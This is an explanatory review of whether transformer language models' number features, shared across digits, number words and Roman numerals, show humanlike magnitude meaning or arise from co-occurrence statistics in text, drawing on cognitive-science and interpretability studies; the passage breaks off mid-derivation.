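# Whether number features shared across notations in transformers show humanlike number meaning

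## The question, the human three-code model and what a number feature is

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, learn to predict the next piece of a text from a very large body of human writing. In that writing, the same quantity can appear as the digit "5", the word "five" or the Roman numeral "V", and nothing in the spelling connects them. Yet inside trained models, "5" and "five" partly share a representation, and some internal features respond to a number regardless of its notation. It is still an open question what these cross-format number features represent.

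Two explanations fit the finding that a model shares number features across notations. The model may have formed something like a concept of the quantity five and linked every notation to it. Or it may have learned only that "5" and "five" appear in similar contexts. Both come before "minutes", "people" and "percent", and a network that predicts text well will treat them alike for that reason, much as it does "sofa" and "couch", without any notion of quantity. Children show a similar gap between using number words and understanding them. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases* (Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller, 2025), a review of research on number symbols, notes that many children can recite the count list long before they know the value of each word. A child may point to four objects in turn, count "one, two, three, four", and still not grasp that the last word gives the size of the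 set.

### Three codes and two routes

For adults, the usual point of comparison is the triple-code model, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 1992. *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) describes a version in which people hold numbers in three codes, each with its own function.

The visual digit code represents a number as a string of digits. People rely on it for multi-digit calculation and for telling odd from even by the last digit, such as the 2 in 12. The verbal code represents a number as a sequence of words, and people use it to recall arithmetic they have learned by heart, such as "nine times nine, eighty-one". These facts seem to be stored with other memorized recitations. One patient who could no longer recall 3 × 3 after a stroke had also lost the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers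 and do simple addition and subtraction. The analog magnitude code represents a number as a rough position on an inner number line, with 9 close to 10 and smaller than it. It is the only one of the three codes that represents quantity.

Two-way links join all three codes, so a person can get from a digit to a word in more than one way. On the route through magnitude, someone sees "5", finds its place on the number line, and then finds the word "five". The other route, which Dehaene calls asemantic because it bypasses meaning, runs straight from the digit code to the verbal code. According to Göbel and colleagues' account of the model, a person may take either route or both at once. People may also reach quantity through the word. French speakers say "sixty-twelve" for 72, and *When Numbers Whisper Their Names* reports traces of this wording when they compare the sizes of numbers written in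 digits, which suggests that some of them convert the digits to words first.

The asemantic route matters most here because it lets a person turn a digit into a word without using quantity. Dehaene reports a patient with damage to the left parietal lobe who could read numbers aloud, write them to dictation and recite 3 × 3. But he got 16 percent of larger-or-smaller judgements and 75 percent of simple subtractions wrong, and said that 3 falls midway between 4 and 8. Two patients who could no longer read words showed the reverse pattern. Given 44 pairs of two-digit numbers, they made errors in reading 89 and 91 percent of the pairs aloud, yet both always pointed correctly to the larger number. One read 78 and 76 as "seventy eight, seventy nine" and still pointed to the 78. These are only a handful of cases, but both patterns would be hard to explain with a single path through quantity.

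Healthy adults show a similar but less dramatic result. In *Adults' Arithmetic Builds on Fast and Automatic Processing of Arabic Digits*, Sasanguie and Reynvoet (2014) had 52 adults listen to a number word while looking at either a digit or a group of dots, and decide whether the two matched. If people use quantity to do this, they should take longer to reject a near miss, such as "one" with two dots, than a wider mismatch. With dots they did, taking about 682 milliseconds when the numbers differed by one and 632 when they differed by two. With digits the difference was only about 11 milliseconds and not statistically significant, even though the wide mismatches were seven apart. The two tasks used different numbers, and a missing effect is weaker evidence than a present one. Still, people appear to have matched digits to words without using magnitude.

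Psychologists did not accept the direct route at first, and a rival theory holds that all number processing goes through meaning. *Numbers and Language* (Brysbaert, 2018) reviews the dispute. One early experiment suggested that people name digits as they name pictures, by first identifying what is shown. Later work relied on the finding that when all the items come from one category, people name words faster but pictures more slowly, because related meanings interfere with each other. Digits showed the same pattern as words. Brysbaert now lists the direct route among the few settled findings in the field. A language model that reliably turns "5" into "five" is therefore doing something people can do without thinking about quantity.

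### The marks of a magnitude code

Psychologists cannot see the number line, so they infer it from patterns in speed and error. The best-known pattern is the distance effect, in which people decide that 9 is larger than 5 faster than they decide that 9 is larger than 8. The effect also occurs with two-digit numbers. When asked whether a number is above or below 65, people answer faster for 51 than for 59. The tens digit is enough to answer correctly in both cases, so anyone comparing digit by digit should be equally fast. Dehaene takes this as a sign that people convert the whole numeral into a quantity and compare quantities, roughly as they would compare the lengths of two lines.

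The size effect is that people compare numbers a fixed distance apart more slowly as the numbers grow. For example, they judge 2 against 3 faster than 8 against 9. The ratio effect covers both the distance and size effects, since difficulty depends on how large one number is relative to the other. Telling 10 items from 20 is easier than telling 110 from 120, although each pair differs by ten.

The Weber fraction measures how fine a person's sense of quantity is. It is the smallest difference a person can notice, divided by the quantity itself. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018) pooled published studies in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* and found a mean of 0.22 across 47 samples of young adults. At that value, a person can just tell about 122 dots from 100.

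The arithmetic behind the ratio effect is short. Suppose that each look at a set of n items yields an inner estimate that scatters around n in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of w × n, where w is the Weber fraction. The difference between the estimates for two sets, a and b, then has a standard deviation of w√(a² + b²), and how often a person picks the larger set depends on

|a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)).

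Doubling both numbers leaves this value unchanged, so it depends only on their ratio. When w is 0.22, the value is about 2.0 for comparing 10 with 20, which gives roughly 98 percent correct answers. For comparing 110 with 120, it is about 0.28, and accuracy falls to 61 percent.

The Weber fraction is a less reliable benchmark than it appears. In the same pooled data, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, depending largely on how the experimenters drew the dots and which visual cues they controlled. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* reports values between 0.11 and 0.15 for educated adults. There is no single human value for a language model to match, and a fair comparison would have to give humans and the model the same task.

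### Tokens, hidden states and features

A transformer receives numbers as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as quantities. Software splits the text into tokens beforehand, and the splits differ from model to model. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Llama 3 models give each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. The Gemma model studied in *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) takes numbers one digit at a time.

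The model then looks up a list of values for each token, called its embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list based on the surrounding tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The Gemma model has 48 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,840 values. The "5" in "5 minutes" and the "5" in "Channel 5" have the same embedding, but their hidden states grow more different as they pass through the layers.

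A hidden state is a point in a space with 3,840 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for some property of the input, and a hidden state has the feature to the degree that it extends in that direction. If the hidden states for "5", "five" and "V" extend far along one direction, and those for other numbers do not, that direction is a cross-format feature for five.

Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and other works call superposition. The features' directions therefore can't all be at right angles to one another, and *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that activating one feature also slightly activates others. A feature's faint response to both "5" and "five" is therefore weak evidence that it represents the number in both notations.

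Researchers often separate the features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on a model's hidden states. It learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions chosen from a very large set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that the autoencoder's middle layer is much wider than the model's own layers, so each direction can represent one thing. The autoencoder doesn't label the directions. A person or another model writes each label after looking at the texts that activate the direction, so a label such as "the number five" is an interpretation of a pattern of responses.

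With a probe, the researcher instead starts with a property, such as the size of a number, and trains a simple classifier or regression to read it out of the hidden states. Success shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as the method's main weakness, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise warn against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the hidden states for the parts of the image that held the objects changed the model's answer, though probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count easily from the hidden states for those parts, but altering them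 no longer changed the answer.

To find out what a model uses, researchers change a hidden state in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y and stores the partial sum at a particular location. Given 1, 2, 3, the network outputs 6. Researchers then run it on 4, 5, 6 and copy the state at that location into the run on 1, 2, 3. If the location holds the partial sum, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To apply the same test across notations, researchers can copy the supposed number feature from a run on "seven" into a run on "5" and check whether the model continues as if it had received 7.

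### Two kinds of convergence

Researchers use words like "shared", "universal" and "convergent" for two different findings about numbers in language models, and the two are easy to confuse.

A single model can converge on similar hidden states for the same number in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), for example, a single probe can recover a number's size from both decimals and scientific notation. Separate models can also converge on similar representations of the same notation. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports this for the number embeddings of several model families. Neither kind of convergence implies the other. Every model could arrange digits in the same pattern but represent number words differently, and one model could represent "5" and "five" similarly in an arrangement that no other model has.

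Only convergence within a model bears directly on cross-format features. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of meaning than it looks, because they all learn from much the same text. Fu and colleagues found that number embeddings in many kinds of network repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A period of 10 gives a mod-10 feature, which is shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as 2, 32 and 172. The same periods appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Such a count involves no concept of quantity, so models can agree on this pattern without having one.

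Juan and colleagues also distinguish degrees of convergence inside a model. Two routes to the number 52 might use the same directions. They might use different directions but keep the same arrangement of numbers relative to one another, so that a rotation and a rescaling map one onto the other. The team found this when it compared sums in text with sums in images. Or the two might look alike only because the model is about to print the same digit in both cases. That similarity would come from the output and would not be evidence of how the model represents number.

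### What humanlike number meaning would take

To match the analog magnitude code, a model's internal number code would have to be shared across notations, arrange numbers by quantity, be used in the model's computations, and connect with quantities outside text.

A cross-format feature meets the sharing requirement by definition. Finding one is weak evidence of humanlike number meaning, because a code that represented "5" and "five" only as interchangeable words would meet the requirement too. Psychologists also dispute how fully the human code meets it.

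An ordering by quantity is harder to find. It would put 5 nearer to 6 than to 9, and a humanlike version would also place large numbers closer together than small ones. A mod-10 feature doesn't do this, since it groups 2 with 172. Even a correct sequence doesn't establish quantity, because the alphabet is also a sequence, and H is not twice D as 8 is twice 4. The patient who placed 3 midway between 4 and 8 did quite well at finding the middle of two letters, weekdays, months or musical notes. Dehaene's case suggests that people can lose quantity and still keep order, so a model could plausibly represent order without quantity.

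Evidence that a model computes with the code has to come from interventions, because a probe can succeed on information the model does not use. The task matters as much as the method, because people can produce "four plus two, six" by completing a memorised phrase, and a model trained on enough text can do the same. Comparing unfamiliar numbers, estimating and finding a midpoint are harder to do from memory.

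The link to quantities outside text is the most contested of the four, because anyone who thinks text statistics can themselves amount to a concept of quantity will want to weaken or drop it. The case for keeping it rests on what number is for people. *Neural foundations and functional specificity of number representations* (Piazza and Eger, 2015) distinguishes number as a perceived property of sets, which infants and several other species pick up without language, from number as a symbol, a cultural invention that stands for the size of a set, the intensity of a continuous quantity or a place in a list. In the triple-code model, the magnitude code links the two. A network trained on text alone has only the symbols. One that also takes in images could in principle have both, but the images in the Gemma experiments showed printed sums, which are also symbols. An image of five scattered dots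 would be a better test of whether a network links number symbols to perceived quantities.

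## The case for a number concept independent of notation

The most ambitious reading of the evidence is that a transformer has a single representation of each number and uses it for every notation. Its early layers convert "5", "five" or "V" into that representation, its middle layers compute with it, and its last layers turn the result back into digits or words. On this view, the shared representation is only part of the hidden state. The rest can differ between "5" and "five", because the model also has to track the notation to continue "five plus three equals" with "eight" rather than "8".

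If this position is right, a researcher should be able to take the number out of one token and combine it with the notation of another. Expressions with the same value should have similar hidden states even if they share no symbols. Editing a number in one notation should also change what the model writes in another. Because the numbers are the same whichever model learns them, separately trained models should arrange them in much the same way.

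### Separating a number from its sequence

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate numbers from the tokens that express them. They studied attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from one token to another. In models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, they found heads that map a token to the next one in its sequence, so that "Monday" gives "Tuesday" and "first" gives "second". They tested eight sequences: digits up to 200, number words up to twenty, ordinals up to tenth, letters, and the days and months in full and abbreviated. A single head could handle so many sequences most easily if the tokens reached it in a common form.

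The team looked for that form in Pythia-1.4B, at an early point where the model has processed each token on its own, without its context. Their hypothesis was that the representation of a token is a sum of two parts:

token = index part + sequence part

If a token's representation combines an index part and a sequence part, "February" would be "second" plus "month". Researchers trained a linear map to extract the index part and treated the remainder as the sequence part. Adding the index part of "February" to the sequence part of "Monday" should then give "Tuesday". The sum decoded to the right token for all 500 held-out pairs of tokens.

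That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The held-out pairs were new combinations of familiar tokens, and a map of this size has enough parameters to memorize an index for each of a few hundred tokens. The Roman numerals are a better test because they were not in the map's training data. Gould and colleagues combined the index parts of I to XII with each of the other sequences. "IV" with the months gave "April", and "VII" with the number words gave "seven". They report errors only for I, V and X, which are also letters. The map treated them as 9, 22 and 24, their places in the alphabet. With the ordinals, which stop at "tenth", V gave "second" and X gave "fourth", matching the last digits of 22 and 24. These mistakes are reasonable because a "V" on its own could be a letter or a numeral.

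In informal tests, the same map extracted 3 from "triangle" and 7 from "week". Two examples are weak evidence, but a triangle isn't the third item in any list, so the map must have picked up the number of sides, or at least an association between the word and the number three.

The recombined tokens worked less well as input to the model than they had in the decoding step. Gould and colleagues fed them to the successor head, which should have output the next item in each sequence. It produced the right token for 90 percent of the held-out pairs but only 12.5 percent of the Roman numeral combinations. Some errors had the right number in the wrong notation. For instance, the index of VI combined with the digits gave "VII" instead of "7". Others were non-numeric fragments such as "cs". The team suspects that its map extracted some of the sequence part along with the index, and that this residue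 affected the head's output but not the decoding.

Gould and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the same representations. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most lowered the probability of the correct successor. Numbers with the same last digit usually shared this feature, which gave the team ten mod-10 features. These features are present in words as well as numerals. For example, the feature for 2 is present in "second", "February", "twelve" and "32".

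A probe also supported this finding. The team trained it to read the last digit of numbers from 0 to 500 written in digits, then applied it without further training to number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, days and months. It was right for 94 of 102 tokens, compared with about ten expected from guessing. It failed on V, X, XV, January, December, Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Since the probe learned only from digits, its success with "seven" means that the model represents the last digit of "seven" and of "17" in much the same direction.

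Editing the features also changes the head's output. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the successor head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89 percent of cases for numbers in the twenties and 53 percent for months. They often failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head favours larger numbers, and they did not work for days or letters. The mod-10 features alone do not produce this preference, so Gould and colleagues infer that the head also uses other numerical information. That information would have to include something about order, although neither a position in a list nor a last digit is itself a quantity.

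More recent work has narrowed the claim that different models contain the same successor mechanism. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three small models, Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE, which all continued five-item sequences correctly 76 to 81 percent of the time. In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidate heads attended mainly to the current item, as Gould and colleagues had described. In Pythia 1B, the leading candidate head put 91 percent of its attention on the preceding token. Models can evidently perform this task about equally well using different mechanisms, so the claim that they share a representation of number would need separate evidence.

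### Different expressions with the same value

Evidence from single tokens does not show whether a model also represents whole expressions similarly when they mean the same number. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it does, drawing on a theory of the brain in which one region, the hub, integrates meaning from sight, hearing and the other senses. In a language model, the hub would be a shared space in the middle layers where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whatever their form. Wu and colleagues report this pattern for arithmetic, English and Chinese sentences, program code, images and sounds.

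For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues used 1,123 simple sums and products, each written in digits and in English words. They compared the hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The hidden states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were highly similar. They point out that this is expected, because the embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close. Adding up the embeddings of the separate words would make the two expressions look alike without any arithmetic.

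Comparing "5+3" with "two plus six" is more interesting. The two expressions have no number in common in either notation, so matching individual symbols cannot explain a similarity between them. Both equal 8, which appears in neither expression and which the model would have to work out. Similarity was higher across about 13,000 such pairs than across 1.2 million pairs with different values. If the result holds up, the model is at least partly representing the value of the whole expression, not just its symbols.

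The similarity has two other possible explanations. It could come partly from the size of the numbers being added rather than from the expressions' totals, because expressions with equal values tend to contain numbers of similar size, whereas the comparison group includes pairs as far apart as "5+3" and "ninety plus seven". Even that would require the model to represent size across notations. The similarity could also come from the answer the model is about to give, as Juan and colleagues warned. The natural answers here would be "8" and "eight", so this explanation also requires a link between notations, but the link could be between two symbols.

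Wu and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state to show which token the model would print if it stopped there. Given an unfinished equation such as "8=5+", the model should print "3". Until about layer 25, the lens showed similar probabilities for the digit "3" and the word "three", even though the input contained no English. After that, the digit became more probable. This pattern could come from a notation-neutral code that the last layers convert into digits, or from a close association between the two symbols. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations because it only shows which tokens a hidden state resembles.

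Wu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this shared space by editing its hidden states. They obtained hidden states from English phrases that call for a particular number, such as "Eight equals to five plus", and calculated the difference between the states for "three" and "two". In the equation "4=1+3", they applied this difference at the plus sign, aiming to make the model write 2 instead of 3. They expected the model to then make up the missing 1 by writing "4=1+2+1". At the best setting, this happened in more than 90 percent of 846 sums.

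Once the model had printed "4=1+2", the visible text was enough to show that the sum was one short. This explains the extra "+1" more simply than Wu and colleagues' view that the edit affected the model's reasoning. The more important result is that a difference measured in English words changed a digit, which is causal evidence of a link between notations. However, the edits were made late, at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, when the model is close to producing its output. At that stage, a direct connection from "two" to "2", like the asemantic route in people, could have the same effect as a shared concept.

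### Shared parts in newer models

The position looked much weaker in 2020. *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Johnson, Mak and colleagues, 2020) examined three early multilingual models in English, Japanese, Danish and French. It used only spelled-out numbers, so that a model could not succeed by mapping words onto digits. The probes could usually tell a valid number from a scrambled one such as "two hundred three and fifty", so the models had learned how number words combine in the four languages. But the probes mostly could not tell which of two numbers was larger, and so found little trace of magnitude. The probe in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* showed that later models do better, at least for notations built from digits.

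Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, gave three models equations such as "3*1-2=?" and versions spelled out in English and Chinese. In every layer after the embedding, a linear classifier could separate both kinds of equation from ordinary language. Even questions with numerical answers, such as one about the atomic number of hydrogen, fell on the language side. Equations in digits and in words therefore share something that other text about numbers lacks.

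Yet a classifier could also tell the digit equations from the spelled-out ones with perfect accuracy. The model therefore does not discard the notation, but its hidden states could still contain a shared number part. If a hidden state is the sum of a number part and a notation part, as Gould and colleagues proposed, a classifier can always use the notation part to tell the notations apart.

Word problems are harder to reconcile with a number concept independent of notation. The classifier placed them with ordinary language in every layer, and they formed their own cluster. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models have many arithmetic regions, one for each task format, instead of a universal one. However, they examined only the hidden state at the last token, and they say causal tests are still needed.

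A study of individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers, suggests how both findings could be true. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in symbolic expressions, code and word problems. The overlap between the three formats was greatest for a fairly short list of top-ranked neurons, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. This pattern held for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A small set of shared neurons could therefore serve a similar function across formats, even though the hidden states differ in most other respects.

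Sharing across languages is also partial. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, used the same maths problems in English, German, French and Hindi to look for weights that matter for maths problems but not for general reading. The sets for each language overlapped well above chance in the middle layers and much less in the first and last few. English and Hindi, which use different scripts, shared relatively few of these weights. Slightly strengthening the weights mainly corrected calculation errors and left the model's reasoning largely unchanged, so they seem to be involved in arithmetic.

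The location of the overlap fits the three-stage picture, in which notation matters most at input and output. But shared neurons and weights are evidence of a shared procedure. A model could use the same ones to add in both notations without ever representing "7" and "seven" alike.

### Agreement between models

Another argument for a number concept is based on the similarity between models. When many networks with different designs and training develop the same structure, one explanation is that the structure reflects something real. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) starts from a general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different types of input, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Numbers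 are an appealing case because 8 follows 7 in every language and every collection of text.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* provides the most direct evidence. The team compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They measured how similar the numbers were to each other within each model, then checked whether these similarity patterns matched between models. For every pair of models, the patterns matched better for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens. The team also split the embeddings into waves that repeat at different intervals along the number line, and found that all eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but random tokens showed no comparable agreement.

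The pattern is also consistent across the layers of each model. Probes trained on all layers but one could read numbers from the remaining layer with close to 100 percent accuracy, except in the first and last layers. The numbers came from ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and the test numbers did not appear in the probes' training data. The wave pattern also seems to matter for calculation. When a model was about to answer wrongly, pushing its hidden states towards the expected pattern corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. These are best-case figures, because the team chose the push strength that worked best for each layer and operation.

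Nearly all of the evidence concerns digits, which leaves a gap in the case for a number concept independent of notation. The team also tested the words "one" to "ten", but with a new probe trained on nine of the words and tested on the tenth. It identified between five and eight of the ten, depending on the model. Results were better for days (six of seven) and months (eleven of twelve). These results suggest that models arrange number words in a wave-like way similar to digits, but they do not show that "seven" lies where "7" does. Testing that would require training a probe on digits and applying it to words, as Gould and colleagues did for last digits.

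Fu and colleagues found the same periods in the raw counts of number tokens, and any argument that agreement shows a real concept also has to account for this.

### Two languages with nothing in common

Riemenschneider and Frank tested when convergence should occur. They trained small transformers on arithmetic in two invented languages that had no tokens in common. No training example linked a number in one language to its counterpart in the other, so a model could learn the match only from how the numbers relate to one another, not from translations or shared neighbouring words.

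The arithmetic used the numbers from 0 to 112 and wrapped around at 113, as hours do on a clock, so that 112 + 2 = 1. With addition alone, the relations do not settle which number is which. Suppose that someone doubles every number in the second language. The fact 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is equally true. More generally, one can replace every x that goes into a sum by kx + d, and every answer x by kx + 2d, because

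(ka + d) + (kb + d) = k(a + b) + 2d.

There are 112 possible values of k and 113 of d, so there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers and keep every sum correct. Adding perfectly in both languages therefore doesn't require a model to match 7 in one with 7 in the other.

Other operations reduce the ambiguity. Subtraction identifies zero, since a − a = 0 under any relabelling, but not the other numbers. Choosing the larger of two numbers identifies all of them, because the only relabelling that preserves their order is the one that changes nothing. Doubling modulo 113, for example, turns 3 into 6 and 57 into 1, so "57 is the larger of 3 and 57" becomes "1 is the larger of 6 and 1", which is false.

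The models' results closely matched this reasoning. The table's similarity columns give the cosine similarity between hidden states for the same answer in the two languages. For the transfer columns, Riemenschneider and Frank trained the model to recognize a particular answer in one language and tested it in the other, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training | Numbers the task fixes | Similarity for zero | Similarity for other numbers | Transfer for answer 0 | Transfer for answer 1 |
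|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Subtraction | Zero | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | Zero | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and choosing the larger | All | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

Extra practice did not explain the difference, because training on a second copy of the addition task produced almost no alignment.

This is probably the best available evidence for a number concept. It shows that a network can match numbers across two notations that never appear in the same contexts, and that it aligns the whole set using information about which number is larger. Real text is full of such information, in prices, scores, rankings and dates.

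The same experiment weakens some of the other evidence. Even with addition alone, the two languages used almost the same small region of the model's hidden states, and removing the region identified from one language destroyed the model's ability to add in the other. Yet within that region, the two languages' hidden states for the same number pointed in unrelated directions. Two languages can therefore share a region that the model uses without sharing any representations of individual numbers, which is a reason for caution about overlapping neurons and weights in larger models.

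These were one-layer networks with 113 numbers, and the alignment was incomplete even in the best condition. When Riemenschneider and Frank had the model work out a sum in one language and read off the answer in the other, it was right only 12.5 percent of the time, against a chance rate of about 1 percent. They note that real multilingual text offers more direct clues, such as shared tokens, translated passages and similar contexts. The experiment therefore shows that relations between numbers can align notations, but not that they do so in ordinary language models. And because those relations reached the network only as patterns among symbols, the result also fits the view that number features come from the statistics of text.

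## The case that co-occurrence in text explains the shared features

The rival explanation is that a number feature shared across notations reflects only how people use the symbols in text. A model can have and use such a feature even if the feature doesn't represent an amount.

Explaining the shared features by co-occurrence requires fewer assumptions than explaining them by a number concept, because every language model has to learn which words go together. But this explanation works only if the statistics of text are rich enough to produce the features researchers have found.

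### First-order and second-order co-occurrence

First-order co-occurrence means that two symbols appear near each other. Contracts contain phrases such as "within five (5) days", and a model trained on enough of them can learn the link directly. Second-order co-occurrence means that two symbols appear near the same other words. For example, "5" and "five" both come before "minutes", though a given document may contain only one of them.

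Two symbols can often appear together without appearing in similar contexts, and the reverse is also possible. "Bread" and "butter" often appear together, but a writer can rarely replace one with the other. "Sofa" and "couch" are nearly interchangeable, but most writers pick one and keep to it, so the two seldom share a sentence. "5" and "five" are more like "sofa" and "couch", so second-order co-occurrence (appearing in similar contexts) is the more promising explanation for their shared features.

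Simple word-embedding systems such as word2vec give each word one vector and learn only from which words appear near which. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that these vectors capture the main patterns in a table of associations. For words i and j, the entry in the table is roughly

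log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is how often the two words appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each appears overall. The entry is zero if the words meet as often as chance would predict, positive if they meet more often and negative if they meet less often.

### A toy example

A small hypothetical collection of text has four number tokens and four contexts. "2" and "two" tend to appear near "bicycle", while "3" and "three" tend to appear near "triangle". Digits usually appear with "%", and number words with "of them". No digit appears near a number word, so the two notations have no first-order co-occurrence.

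| Count | bicycle | triangle | % | of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| two | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| three | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Each row and column adds up to 20, and the whole table adds up to 80. If tokens and contexts were unrelated, the expected count in each cell would be 20 × 20 / 80 = 5. The association is therefore log2(count / 5), which is 1 for a token and context that occur together twice as often as expected by chance.

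| Association | bicycle | triangle | % | of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | −1.32 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| two | 0.68 | −1.32 | −2.32 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −1.32 | 0.68 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| three | −1.32 | 0.68 | −2.32 | 0.85 |

Subtracting the row for "3" from the row for "2" gives

2 − 3 = (2, −2, 0, 0),

and subtracting "three" from "two" gives

two − three = (2, −2, 0, 0).

The difference between the two values has the same direction in both notations. "2 − two" and "3 − three" both give (0, 0, 3.17, −3.17), a notation direction at right angles to the value direction. Each row is the average of all four rows plus a value part and a notation part, the same form as the index and sequence parts that Gould and colleagues extracted from a transformer. Adding the value part of "2" and the notation part of "three" to the average gives exactly the row for "two".

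None of this depends on quantity, because the same counts could come from a mixture of British and American English, with "lorry" and "truck" in place of "2" and "two", and "flat" and "apartment" in place of "3" and "three". The contexts might be "driver", "tenant", "motorway" and "freeway". In both dialects, the difference between the vehicle word and the housing word would again be (2, −2, 0, 0), which nobody would call an amount. The table also has no order. If we added "4" and "four" with their own most frequent context, such as "square", and counts in the same pattern, 4 would be exactly as far from 2 as from 3.

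*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives the general condition for such patterns. Its theory treats each word as a set of attributes. Differences between words line up, as they do here, when each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others. In the toy example, value affects only the first two columns and notation only the last two. In real English text, value and notation interact, since people write "Henry V" but not "Henry 5". The theory still holds when the counts are quite noisy, but because of this interaction, co-occurrence should produce features that digits and words share only in part. Researchers also find partial sharing in large models.

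### Interchangeable tokens in a transformer

In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) created artificial synonyms to test whether a transformer picks up this kind of structure. They gave each of the 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary a twin, then chose randomly between the two at every position in the training text. The twins therefore had the same contexts, and nothing else connected them, because a transformer receives only a token's identity, not its spelling.

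After training on 1.2 billion tokens of books, the twins' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with higher values for frequent tokens. A word2vec model trained on the same data aligned the twins even more closely, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

The team then trained the transformer further on language-understanding tasks, using only one token from each pair. It scored 71 percent with those tokens and 71 percent with their twins, which it had not seen in the tasks. Shared contexts were enough to produce this transfer, so transfer from one notation to another need not reflect a shared concept. The shared representations may still have carried information about meaning, since the model could apply whatever it had learned about a word to both twins.

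Natural variants such as "now" and "Now" had a similarity of only about 0.4. Merging each pair into a single token made the model's predictions worse, because the difference between the variants had been informative. Digits and number words are more like these natural variants than like perfect duplicates, since writers usually write "5%" but "five of them".

### How changing the text changes number features

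Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how text shapes number features. They found the periods of 2, 5 and 10 by taking the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in order and measuring how strongly the values rise and fall with each period, where a strong period shows up as a spike.

The raw counts of each number in the training text have the same spikes, probably because people favour round numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes round numbers as disproportionately frequent in language. If 10, 20 and 30 are each more common than their neighbours, the counts peak every ten numbers.

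Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a usable mod-10 feature, meaning one that lets a linear probe separate numbers by their last digit. Without a spike, all ten last-digit groups have the same average embedding, so a linear probe can't separate them. But however strong the spike is, numbers with the same last digit can still be so spread out that the groups overlap and no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing.

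Their proof of the second point places each number on a line at

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

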